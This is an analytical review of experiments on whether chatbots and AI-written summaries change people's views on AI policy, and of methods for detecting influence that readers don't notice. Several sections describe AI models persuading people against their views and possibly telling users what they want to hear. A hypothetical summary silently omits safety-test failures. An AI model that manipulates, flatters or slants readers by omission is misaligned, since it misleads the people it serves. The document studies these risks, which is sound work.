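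People can become more worried about AI without changing their policy views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. People who read an earlier date were slightly more worried, but their views on government safety nets did not significantly change. A chatbot that convinces people AI is coming soon may likewise have little effect on what they want done about it.

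Texts that argue about policy seem more effective at changing policy views. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, tested competing political narratives about AI's economic effects. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences but reduced their potential to mobilise. People may change their survey answers long before they are willing to act on them, perhaps because answering a survey takes little effort.

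Live argument can shift beliefs further than any of these texts did, at least among people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent at a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience was not typical, since its starting estimate was ten times the 5 per cent median among AI researchers. People who knew less about the subject shifted more, which fits Karell's suggestion that slanted text works best on unfamiliar topics.

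### Between open argument and wording

Hou and colleagues found that open argument shifted people's attitudes by about 10 points, while a change in wording had almost no effect. If default output differs from a balanced text only in its choice of verbs, it probably has little immediate effect.

But default output could also differ in which facts it includes, and neither result isolates the effect of that difference. Hou and colleagues kept the facts the same in both versions of each article, while the danger packet changed the facts, tone and conclusion all at once. The invented news summaries from the first section differ mainly in their facts, and both keep the calm tone of a report.

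Readers can also easily tell openly slanted articles apart. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who read positive or negative news articles about robots that work alongside factory staff rated the two kinds differently on almost every scale except interest. Readers have much less to react to in a summary that leaves out one fact.

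An omission also gives readers less to be persuaded by. If 400 words about the risks of AI lower support for its development by 11 points, leaving out one sentence about a failed safety test probably changes support by a point or two at most. None of these experiments was designed to detect a shift that small.

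## Does talking with a chatbot change attitudes toward AI policy?

People talking with a chatbot can challenge claims about AI that they doubt or ask for more when they agree, which they can't do with an article. The experiment behind DeliberationBench, a standard Hewitt and colleagues proposed for judging AI influence, tested how such conversations affect people's views. It is relevant to the claim about acceleration because nobody told the models to persuade, and more than half of the questions were about AI.

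The 4,088 American participants first rated several policy proposals from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour). The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, while the control group talked to it about travel. Everyone then rated the same proposals again.

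Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average. The models' only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or maker, so their replies were close to default output. Participants started from an editable message asking the model to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. This opening probably draws more balanced answers than a plain request to summarise a bill.

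Six of the topics were about chatbots. The proposals on these topics came from the Meta Community Forum, a 2023 deliberative poll in which 393 Americans read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Hewitt and colleagues count 34 chatbot proposals in their table of topics, but their full list has 36, the number needed to reach their total of 65. They chose these proposals because the poll was recent, and acknowledge that chatbots may not be the most urgent subject for democratic debate.

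### How much did people's views change?

People's second ratings of the AI proposals differed from their first by 1.30 points on average, compared with 0.94 for the proposals about taxes, benefits, voting and energy. A difference of 1.30 would be 13 points on a 100-point scale, which looks larger than the 9.4 points in the average condition of the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the models were trying to persuade.

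However, the British figure measures movement toward one side compared with a control group, while the 1.30 is the average size of the change in either direction. If one person moves from 4 to 6 and another from 6 to 4, the average size of the change is 2 points, but the group's average opinion stays the same.

Some of the 1.30 is also noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Suppose that nobody changes their mind, but each answer contains a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gap between two answers is then

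2σ ÷ √π ≈ 1.13σ.

An error of about 1.15 points would be enough to produce the whole 1.30. The real error was probably smaller, since people who discussed their topic changed significantly more than people who discussed travel. The conversations had an effect, but it accounts for only part of the 1.30.

The higher figure for AI may reflect less consistent answers rather than easier persuasion, since few people have a settled opinion on questions such as whether a chatbot should cite their local newspapers. Participants' own reports fit this explanation. About 43.8 per cent of those who discussed an AI topic said the conversation had changed their views, compared with 44.0 per cent for political topics. But the extra change on AI could also be real change that people didn't notice, and the next section explains why self-reports can't settle this.

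### The match with deliberative polls

Random errors go in both directions, so averaging over many people cancels most of them. About 255 people discussed each topic, so if their changes varied as much as the 1.30 suggests, chance would typically move a proposal's average rating by only about a tenth of a point.

Hewitt and colleagues compared these average changes with the changes in the original deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the chats. This association was significant for both the AI proposals (p = 0.01) and the political ones (p = 0.02). It was not significant for either in the travel group, but that group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect.

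The researchers interpret the match as a sign that the models' influence was broadly good. How convincing this is depends on how reliable the polls are. As the researchers acknowledge, experts have to choose the briefing materials. A 2023 poll about chatbots also goes out of date quickly. If a chatbot changed someone's mind with information nobody had in 2023, the resulting difference from the poll would count against the chatbot.

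*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay about the project by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, raises another problem. A model could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by giving them faulty arguments or only one side of the story. A good score on the benchmark therefore wouldn't rule out this kind of influence, which the invented summaries of AI news might have.

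A good score wouldn't rule out a consistent slant either. Suppose that three proposals would each give chatbots more freedom, and that support for them changes as follows:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After deliberation | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| After talking to a chatbot | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The two rows are perfectly correlated, but the chatbot moved people 0.3 points further toward freedom than deliberation did on every proposal, and it reversed deliberation's result on the third. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating any proposal where the two results differ greatly, especially if the difference benefits the company that made the model. This check could still miss a small slant spread evenly over many proposals.

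### Did people become more favourable to AI?

For each proposal, the researchers chart the shares of opponents (0 to 3), moderates (4 to 6) and supporters (7 to 10) before and after the conversations. These categories can exaggerate or hide a change. Someone who moves from 6 to 7 counts as a new supporter, while a move from 7 to 10 doesn't show up at all.

The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues shows that ordinary conversations can change people's views on AI policy, but not that they make those views more pro-AI. The study doesn't combine the AI proposals into one score for or against AI, and doing so would be difficult. Some proposals would give chatbots more freedom, such as letting informed users have romantic relationships with them. Others would restrict chatbots, for instance by limiting them to friendly companionship. Ten of the 36 are about which sources chatbots should use or whose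 perspectives they should present, and a person could take either side on these without being more or less favourable to AI.

The conversations may also have pushed people in opposite directions. Talking to a chatbot made opinions slightly more spread out, raising the standard deviation on the AI proposals by 0.10 points, whereas deliberation had made opinions less spread out in the earlier polls on US policy. The evidence is weak, because across all the proposals the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear. If chatbots do the same in conversations about the pace of AI, enthusiasts could become keener and worried people more worried without changing the average.

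### Similar effects from six models

All six models affected opinions to a similar degree. The differences between them were significant on only one topic, US emissions targets, and were no longer significant there after correction for the number of tests. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

Participants found DeepSeek's replies accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities. Yet the two had about the same influence on participants' attitudes, so how people rate a chatbot seems to be a poor guide to how much it changes their minds.

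Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity encouraging. It eases the worry that one company's chatbot has an unusual influence on its users, but all the models could still share a slant.

### Chatbots that argued against people's views

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a second large experiment, in which models argued an assigned side in conversations with 8,913 people. Each person discussed three of nine controversial topics. Three of the nine were about AI: whether self-driving cars will improve safety and replace human drivers, whether schools should allow generative AI in teaching, and whether courts should use AI in decisions such as sentencing and parole. The others included nuclear power, disposable plastics and genetic engineering of unborn babies.

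Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10. A model that presented itself as a helpful assistant then tried to move them toward the opposite view over more than five turns, and they gave a final rating. The researchers calculated each person's shift as

- final rating − initial rating, for people who started at 5 or below
- initial rating − final rating, for people who started at 6 or above.

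A positive number therefore means that someone moved the way the model wanted. The average shift ranged from 1.83 points for Qwen 2.5 to 2.36 for Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The share of conversations with any positive shift ranged from 41 per cent for Qwen to 63 per cent for Claude. (The text mentions ten models, but the results cover nine.)

Those average shifts would be about 20 to 26 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found a shift of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model, so the Shanghai shifts would be remarkably large if correct.

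The reported averages probably aren't net shifts across all conversations, because they are inconsistent with the success rates. If 59 per cent of Qwen's conversations produced no shift or a negative one, the successful 41 per cent would need an average shift of at least 4.5 points to bring the overall average to 1.83. The standard deviation would then be at least 2.2, but Shanghai AI Lab reports 1.42. The averages may ignore the direction of change, like the 1.30 in DeliberationBench, or leave out people whose attitudes didn't change.

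The success rates can also count chance variation in people's answers as persuasion. Someone whose real opinion is about 8 might happen to answer 9 the first time and 8 the second, which counts as a success even if the model had no effect. Extreme first answers tend to drift toward the middle, and the model was always pushing in that direction. A control group would show how much of this drift happens without the model, but Shanghai AI Lab doesn't describe one.

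Comparisons between models are more trustworthy, since the drift should be about the same whichever model people talk to. Among people who talked to Claude, 63 per cent moved in the intended direction and about 15 per cent moved the other way. For Qwen, the figures were 41 per cent and about 28 per cent. If both models talked to similar people, such a large gap is hard to explain without some real persuasion.

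These results don't show whether the models were better at arguing for AI than against it. People who supported or opposed AI in courts heard arguments for the other side, and the published results combine both groups across all nine topics. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether the models were more persuasive on one side, as GPT-4o was on feminism.

### When language models stand in for people

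The 2026 edition of the Shanghai report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't provide that breakdown. It summarises the earlier human experiment and adds new tests in which a language model plays the person being persuaded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 99 per cent of these conversations.

In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested how persuasive models were with simulated participants and with people. The simulated participants moved in the intended direction in 76 per cent of conversations, compared with 51 per cent for humans, so simulated results should not be assumed to hold for people. Such tests may still help to rank models, because the models that were more persuasive with people also tended to be more persuasive with the simulated participants.

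This matters for DeliberationBench because Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to test each new model on simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation produces unusual results. They plan to validate the simulation against human data first, which seems essential. Simulated people who agree too readily could make a harmless model look dangerous, or hide a difference between two models if both persuaded them almost every time.

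### A debate among AI personas

Rodriguez-Vega, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Opinion*, had people watch AI personas argue with one another. The personas were a social advocate, a legislator who favoured rules, and an industry optimist who welcomed speed and disruption. They appeared as simple geometric shapes and spoke aloud. A human moderator introduced the session and kept time, but was not allowed to comment on the arguments.

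The main audience was 120 students aged 14 to 17, who watched a debate on AI and disinformation. A second audience of 25 adults at a policy session watched a debate on Europe's independence in AI. Each 25-minute debate was followed by 20 minutes of audience questions. Everyone answered a questionnaire before and after.

Students chose a priority for governing AI before and after a debate, from options such as education, freedom and strict limits. The second time, 38.4 per cent chose a different option. Rodriguez-Vega and colleagues call this change "cognitive destabilization" and attribute it to the debate.

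But the study had no control group, so nobody knows how many students would have changed their answers anyway. Suppose each student has a real favourite among three options, picks it 77 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. About 38 per cent would then give different answers on two occasions without changing their minds. A short multiple-choice question about an unfamiliar subject could plausibly be that unreliable.

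The number of students who switched to strict limits also equaled the number who switched away from them, so there was no net movement (McNemar's test, p = 1.000). Random answering would produce this pattern, as would a balanced debate that persuaded some students in each direction.

Randomly assigning half of the students to watch a debate on an unrelated subject would have helped separate these explanations. Extra switching in the AI group would then have been evidence that the debate affected them. Without this comparison, a classmate's remark or the question session could have mattered as much as anything the personas said.

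Rodriguez-Vega and colleagues also claim that the debate produced a "regulatory awakening". After the debate, students' average answer about external laws for AI was 3.48 on a five-point scale, significantly above the neutral midpoint of 3. That comparison can't show a change, because the result would be the same if the average had already been 3.5 before the debate. The question also asked whether students' opinion about the need for laws had changed, so the answers mix support for laws with students' impressions of their own change.

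Students who described the debate in positive terms, such as "useful" or "interesting", scored higher on this question than those who called it weird or boring (3.57 against 2.88). The researchers conclude that fluent AI triggers demand for regulation. But this comparison was not randomised, and students who already cared about AI policy may have both enjoyed the debate more and been more in favour of laws.

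The most striking result is that about 91 per cent of the adults agreed that the AI debate was more truthful than similar debates between people. But there were only 25 adults, so each answer changes the result by about 4 percentage points. They also never watched a human debate for comparison, and may have been expressing a low opinion of politicians. The researchers treat this group as a pilot and call for larger studies, but they also call the result a successful "cognitive stress test", which seems too generous.

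The debate did not make the students trust AI more. Their rating of its reliability for schoolwork fell from 2.90 to 2.71, a change that could be due to chance. If the fall was real, watching AI systems argue fluently may make some people more cautious about them.

### Dividing a safety budget

In a larger Google DeepMind study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people discussed AI policy directly and were asked to help divide a budget between four AI safety priorities. When the topic was privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

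Each person took part in three processes. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy. Participants' policy views changed significantly in all three, and more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent represented them.

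This suggests that arguing for a position, or hearing objections to it, affects people more than handing the task to an agent. That fits the autocomplete experiments, in which writers' attitudes shifted more than those of people who only read a list of arguments. But all three processes made people think about AI policy, so comparing them can't show how much views would have changed after an unrelated conversation. And since the other participants in the discussion were AI agents, the result may not apply to debates between people.

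In separate tests without human participants, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the final budget when they wrote longer messages or were less cooperative. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence of the five models tested. If people delegated decisions about AI policy to agents, and AI enthusiasts had the more influential ones, the group might therefore adopt a more pro-AI policy without any member's attitude toward AI changing.

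### How far these questions are from the pace of AI

One way to judge the distance is to ask whether someone who wants faster AI development and someone who wants slower development could easily give the same answer.

| Study | What people were asked | Could both sides agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | How chatbots should behave, for example whether they should be predictable by default | Easily. The questions concern design, not speed. |
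| Shanghai AI Lab | Whether to use AI for driving, teaching and court decisions | Often. Someone can want rapid research and human judges. |
| Rodriguez-Vega and colleagues | Whether AI needs external laws, and what governance should prioritise | Sometimes. Strict limits might slow development, but could also cover only disinformation. |
| Anthis and colleagues | How to divide a budget between safety priorities | Easily. People divide a fixed total and don't choose how fast AI develops. |

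The debate has the questions closest to the pace of AI development, but also the weakest design. DeliberationBench has the best design for testing a chatbot's default output, though its AI questions are among the least related to pace.

Hewitt and colleagues measured whether talking to a chatbot changes how fast people want energy technologies to spread. Five of their energy questions ask whether the United States should "dramatically accelerate" the use of a particular source of power, such as solar or geothermal energy. The same method could measure views on the pace of AI, but they did not ask about that.

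## How can researchers tell whether an influence went unnoticed?

Suppose someone is shown the invented summary that leaves out the safety failures, and afterwards supports the testing bill a little less. She may not have seen the text at all, if it flashed past too quickly. She may have read it without knowing that an AI wrote it, or known that but thought the summary was balanced. Or she may have noticed the slant but not that her own opinion had changed.

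A finding that readers missed a text's slant doesn't show that they were unaware of changing their minds. A reader may think a summary is balanced, know that she changed her mind after reading it, and believe she had good reason to. Nor does noticing the slant show that a reader was unaffected, since she may feel immune to it and shift her attitude anyway.

### What the AI studies asked

None of the AI experiments described so far hid the words from people, so they don't bear on subliminal influence. Several didn't tell people that an AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues, for example, had readers judge paragraphs without saying who had written them. But withholding the author's identity doesn't show what readers believed, and some may have guessed.

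A stricter method is to tell people something false about the author. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* did this with a task in which people judged emotional expressions. Fifty people believed they were working with another person, but their partner was an AI that tended to answer "more sad". Their own "more sad" answers rose from 50.5 per cent in the first block to 55.3 per cent in the last. Another group was told that a human partner was an AI. Comparing all the combinations of actual and stated partner separates the effect of the content from the effect of thinking that a machine produced it.

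The best-documented questions about whether people noticed an assistant's slant, or a change in their own thinking, come from Jakesch and colleagues. After the writing task and the opinion survey, people who had used the assistant rated their agreement that its suggestions "were reasonable and balanced" and that it "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". Most agreed with the first statement. About 34 per cent of those whose assistant's suggestions matched their view agreed with the second, compared with about 20 per cent of those whose assistant's suggestions opposed it.

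Each statement combines two questions. A suggestion that social media helps distant relatives keep in touch is both reasonable and one-sided, so even an observant writer may not know how to answer. The phrase "thinking and argument" could refer to either a changed opinion or a borrowed sentence. People who agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, and may have been correctly reporting that it had helped with the essay.

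The assistant wasn't uniformly slanted either. Raters found that 86 per cent of the complete sentences it suggested took the intended side. When it finished a sentence the writer had begun, only 62 per cent of its suggestions did, and another 19 per cent argued both sides. Some writers who called the suggestions balanced may therefore have been accurately describing the ones they saw. Williams-Ceci's participants judged their assistant by the same phrase, so the approval of three-quarters of them is hard to interpret for the same reason.

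People can also report bias that isn't there. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), several participants said they had seen biased or sensitive suggestions, although the researchers had found no evidence of bias in the tools' output. The researchers suspected that news coverage of AI bias had primed people to see it.

For this reason an awareness check needs a comparison group that reads a balanced text. Suppose 30 per cent of people who read a slanted summary call it slanted, and so do 20 per cent of people who read a balanced one. If a fifth of readers would say "slanted" about anything, the share *x* who really detected the slant is given by

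0.20 + 0.80*x* = 0.30,

so *x* is 12.5 per cent, well under half of the raw figure. Without the comparison group, nobody could tell.

### Search results about AI

Asking people about bias can also make them suspect it. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tried to avoid this, and the first of their three experiments was about AI. In March 2016 they recruited 378 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about AI and gave them up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, but the order varied. One group saw the pages most favourable to AI first, another saw the most critical pages first, and in a control group the two kinds alternated.

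People placed themselves on a scale between "Pro AI" and "Anti AI" before and after searching. The group with favourable pages on top moved about 6.5 points towards AI, and the group with critical pages on top moved about 13 points away from it, on a scale converted to 100 points and after subtracting the control group's small drift. Critical material also shifted people further in the experiment with articles on benefits and risks.

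People wrote these pages, and the question was whether AI is useful or dangerous, not how fast it should develop. The data are also ten years old. But the experiment shows that reordering the same pages can shift attitudes toward AI among people who are undecided. A chatbot similarly orders information when it summarises search results.

To find out who had noticed the bias, the researchers asked people only whether anything had bothered them during the experiment and, if so, what. In the two biased groups, 38.2 per cent noticed the bias. The question avoids suggesting an answer, but it misses people who saw the bias and weren't bothered by it. In an earlier experiment on an election, Epstein and a colleague found that the 8.6 per cent who recognised the bias shifted further than the rest, so noticing may not protect people much.

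### From open questions to specific ones

Open questions miss people and leading questions invent them, so the sensible course is to ask both kinds, in that order. For a news summary about the testing bill, the questions might run like this, each on a page of its own with no way back:

1. What do you remember about the text?
2. Did anything about it seem odd or unfair?
3. Did it favour faster AI development, slower development, or neither?
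4. Is your view of the bill now more favourable than before you read the text, less favourable, or the same?

Researchers ask about attitudes before any of the questions about the text's slant. A reader who brings up the slant at the first of these questions almost certainly noticed it. A reader who names the correct side only at the third question may be guessing, since one in three random answers would be correct. Answers from the group that read a balanced text show how common such guesses are.

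*Unconscious influences on decision making*, a 2014 critical review by Newell and Shanks, gives four criteria for a good test of whether people noticed an influence. The test should be reliable, so that factors such as a wish to look independent don't distort the answers. It should be relevant, asking about the information that actually drove the decision. It should be immediate, because people forget. And it should be sensitive, giving people the same cues they had when they formed the opinion.

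It is reasonable to ask participants about an influence immediately, but doing so makes it harder to hide the purpose of a study. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately put other questions between the writing task and the main question about social media, and only then asked about the assistant. Some writers could have noticed a slant and forgotten it within those few minutes.

Interviews do better on immediacy and sensitivity. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, 14 writers thought aloud as they wrote, then went over their decisions while Bhat and colleagues replayed each session with the original suggestions on screen. But thinking aloud may make writers examine suggestions more closely than they would at home, and researchers can't interview thousands of people this way.

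### Do people know what influenced them?

All of this assumes that people could answer correctly if researchers asked properly, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that they often can't. On this account, people have little or no direct view of how something affected their judgement, so when asked, they work out whether it would be a plausible cause. Their answer is right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and wrong if it wasn't.

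In one experiment, people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up at a slide that warned of an electric shock, but not at pictures of snakes. Later, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but knew they weren't heartbeats. Yet when researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, the two groups' answers did not differ.

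If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a reader's answer to whether AI text influenced her depends heavily on what she believes about chatbots. Someone who thinks of them as neutral tools will say that a summary didn't influence her, while someone who has read a lot about AI manipulation may report an influence that never happened. Self-reports in the DeliberationBench experiment therefore can't settle whether people's views on AI changed without their noticing.

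A better test is to ask people what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and a colleague in which people stated their opinion and, a week later, wrote an essay against it. They then stated their opinion again and tried to recall their first answer. Control participants recalled theirs accurately, but those whose opinions had moved towards the essay said their opinions had not changed.

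The arithmetic is simple. Measured change is the final answer minus the original one, and remembered change is the final answer minus the recalled one. Subtract the second from the first and the final answer drops out:

unnoticed change = recalled opinion − original opinion.

If a reader first answers 50, later answers 56 and recalls having first answered 55, the reader has moved 6 points and is aware of one of them. Researchers have to subtract the control group's equivalent figure from the 5 unnoticed points, because people misremember even when nothing has influenced them. The recall errors that Jakesch and colleagues found are weaker evidence, because the study had no original answers to compare with what people recalled. People might also claim to have been consistent because they don't like admitting to a change. A small bonus for accurate recall would help to distinguish this reluctance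 from bad memory.

### A reason can be conscious and still incomplete

In the most famous demonstration in this literature, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right and explained their choice by its quality. Nisbett and Wilson interpreted this as an influence of position that the shoppers didn't know about.

Newell and Shanks disagree, following an objection from 1978. Shoppers usually look from left to right. If they compare each pair with the one before and prefer the newer pair when it seems no worse, they will choose the last pair, and "quality" will accurately describe how they chose. Position affects the choice only by setting the order in which they look. Asking about position therefore fails the test of relevance, because position is an earlier cause and not part of the decision itself. Later research also found that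 people can predict their own responses better than observers can, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's claim. Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed.

Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcome the stricter methods but think general scepticism about unconscious processes is unwarranted. Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, replied that many of their commentators had supported the sceptical view. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, had already called the 1977 article's legacy mixed, because almost everyone cited it but nobody was continuing its research programme.

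The claim about AI text could be true even if Newell and Shanks are entirely right about unconscious influence. A reader of the first invented summary might say that she opposes the testing bill because it would delay releases by three months. That is her real reason, and she is conscious of it, but she doesn't know that the model left out the three tests in which the system exceeded its permissions. She reasoned normally from a biased selection of facts. This report counts the influence as unnoticed because she missed the slant, but it would be a mistake to call it unconscious. Most of the worry about default output seems to be about this kind of influence, which researchers can study without taking a position on hidden mental processes.

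### Sorting readers after the fact

An awareness check can mislead researchers if they use it to pick out the participants who didn't notice the influence and then treat a shift in that group's attitudes as evidence of unnoticed influence. Psychologists call this post hoc selection, and it can produce such a finding even when there was no unnoticed influence.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 readers notice the slant and shift by 5 points, while the other 600 neither notice nor shift. The check misses half of those who noticed.

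| Label from the check | Who is in the group | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed (200 readers) | 200 who noticed | 5 points |
| Unaware (800 readers) | 200 who noticed, 600 who didn't | 1.25 points |

The lower figure is (200 × 5 + 600 × 0) ÷ 800, or 1.25 points. With 800 people, a researcher could well find this shift statistically significant and report that slanted text influences readers who don't notice it, when the true effect on those readers is zero. An error of 1.25 points matters here because GPT-4o's default accounts of history shifted readers by only about 2.5 points.

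The same faulty check can also underestimate the shift among readers who didn't notice the influence. If the 400 who notice don't shift at all and the other 600 shift by 5 points, the "unaware" group shows an average shift of 3.75 points. Misclassification makes the two groups look more alike than they are, whichever one is shifting.

Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, shows that the problem doesn't need a check as crude as this one. He simulated 200 people with a score for awareness and a score for how strongly a stimulus affected them. The two were weakly correlated (0.28), and the average effect was 101. Among people whose awareness score was zero or lower, the average effect was still 64. The cause is regression to the mean. Any score is part truth and part luck, and a group chosen for very low scores contains many people who were merely unlucky that time. For standardised scores,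 the expected effect is

*z*(effect) = *r* × *z*(awareness),

where *r* is the correlation. When *r* is small, people at the bottom of the awareness scale are expected to be close to average on the effect. The noisier the check, the smaller *r* becomes, so a bad check gives a more impressive demonstration of unconscious influence than a good one.

Awareness tests often miss awareness that is present. Shanks cites a meta-analysis he co-authored of 67 learning experiments whose awareness tests had all come out non-significant. The pooled results showed a small but clear degree of awareness (*d* = 0.16). The average test had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

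In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to abandon post hoc selection, the practice of analysing only participants classed as unaware. They argue that a rating of "I saw nothing" reflects how cautious someone is as well as how much they saw, and in their own data such ratings were compatible with quite good perception. Similarly, a reader who rates a text "balanced" may have suspected bias but been reluctant to say so. They were responding to recommendations by 32 specialists, most of whom supported post hoc selection, though 97 per cent agreed that researchers should examine how misclassification might have affected the result.

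If researchers know how many noticers the check misses, they can correct the result. In the example, a quarter of the "unaware" group are really noticers, and removing their 5-point shift from the average leaves zero. The miss rate is hard to know, though, because an estimate from a blatantly one-sided text may not hold for a subtle slant, which people will miss more often.

A safer method is to tell a randomly chosen half of the readers about the slant, then compare the two whole groups without sorting readers by whether they noticed it. Williams-Ceci did roughly this with warnings, and people who were warned about the bias shifted about as much as people who weren't. This tests whether knowing about the slant makes a difference, which may be more useful to learn.

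Schmidt and colleagues recommend looking for a change in the materials that moves awareness and effect in opposite directions. Researchers studying AI text could write several versions of a summary, ranging from blunt praise to a subtle omission. If readers notice the slant less with each version but their attitudes shift more, it is hard to argue that only those who noticed it were influenced.

### Tests that don't ask for an opinion

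An implicit measure avoids direct questions by inferring an attitude from speed or errors. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists introduced in 1998. A version for AI could use pictures of AI systems and of people, plus pleasant and unpleasant words, and would go like this:

1. Press the left key for AI and the right key for people.
2. Press left for pleasant words and right for unpleasant ones.
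3. Press left for AI or a pleasant word, and right for people or an unpleasant word.
4. Practise the pictures again with the keys swapped, so that people are on the left.
5. Press left for people or a pleasant word, and right for AI or an unpleasant word.

The score compares response times in steps 3 and 5. Someone who averages 750 milliseconds in step 3 and 850 in step 5 finds it easier to group AI with pleasant things. Dividing the 100-millisecond difference by the standard deviation of their response times, say 200 milliseconds, gives a score of 0.5 in favour of AI over people. *Using Online Implicit Association Tests in Opinion Polling* (2020) describes such a five-part test and proposes it for polls that people take at home.

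The closest existing implicit tests measure attitudes to robots. *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* describes one with ten silhouettes of humans, ten of robots and sixteen words. *Diversity Training With Robots* used a seven-part test before and after an intervention, and a study of slanted text would need the same before-and-after design. But according to *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, no implicit measure of attitudes to artificial agents is generally recognized. Humanoid silhouettes also represent language models poorly, and finding AI pleasant is very different from thinking it should go faster. Phrases such as "speed up AI" and "pause AI" would fit the topic better than pictures, but people may react to speed and delay in general.

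The Affect Misattribution Procedure, which the psychologist Keith Payne and colleagues introduced in 2005, relies on a judgement rather than on speed. Participants see a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to notice it, then a Chinese character, also briefly, and then a pattern that covers the character. They mustn't be able to read Chinese. They say whether the character is more or less pleasant than average and try not to let the picture affect their answer, but their feelings about the picture tend to affect it anyway. If someone calls 60 per cent of characters pleasant after pictures of AI and 50 per cent after neutral pictures, their score is the 10-point difference. One concern is that some people simply rate the picture instead of the character.

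Neither test shows by itself that an attitude is unconscious. *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* quotes an influential definition of implicit associations as traces of experience that people can't identify, or identify wrongly, through introspection. *Assessing the validity of the Self versus other interest implicit association test* uses "implicit" to mean only a quick, automatic, gut-level evaluation. By that definition, a reader could be well aware of an implicit reaction to AI. *Reproducibility of Implicit Association Test (IAT)* (2023), a critical case study of research on racial bias, notes that the inference from speed of association to unconscious bias is only asserted.

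Changes in these scores may also have no effect on behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher et al., 2019) combined 492 studies with more than 87,000 participants. Various procedures changed people's scores, usually by a small amount and in a single session, but changes in behaviour were trivial, and the changes in scores didn't explain them. According to the cross-cultural comparison, implicit measures predict behaviour better than explicit ones. Even if that is right, a score can predict behaviour without a change in the score causing a change in behaviour.

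If slanted summaries moved readers' IAT scores and nothing else, that would be weak evidence that their attitudes toward AI had changed, and almost no evidence of how they would vote on a pause. A less artificial option is to ask people for metaphors for AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected such metaphors, used them to infer how warm, competent and human-like people think AI is, and tested how well these perceptions predict trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. People can offer a metaphor even if they have never thought about the pace of AI development.

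### What became of priming

Many people's idea of unnoticed influence comes from priming, in which exposure to one thing alters the response to another. The evidence is good for small, fast effects. A masked shape or colour that people can't identify can speed up or slow a key press a moment later, and Schmidt and colleagues find some of these demonstrations convincing. Priming became famous for much larger claims, such as a 1996 report that students walked down a corridor more slowly after working with words associated with old age.

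Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated that study in *Behavioral Priming: It's All in the Mind, but Whose Mind?*, using infrared sensors to time the walkers, and found no effect. In a second experiment, they found the effect only when the experimenters expected the students to walk slowly. Another well-known study reported that thinking about professors makes people better at trivia. When 23 laboratories tested this in 2018 with about 4,500 participants, they found a difference of 0.14 percentage points. Shanks makes the same complaint about research on unconscious processes in general, where hundreds of studies have reported positive findings but far fewer findings have held up in independent replications.

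These failures are a good reason to doubt that a stray pro-AI word changes anyone's politics. They are only weak evidence against an effect from slanted summaries, because people who read a summary take in its claims and can think about them.

### When participants guess the purpose

The walking experiment also shows that expectations can produce results that look like an influence. In a survey, the usual danger is a demand effect, such as when readers of an upbeat article about AI give the answers they think the researchers want.

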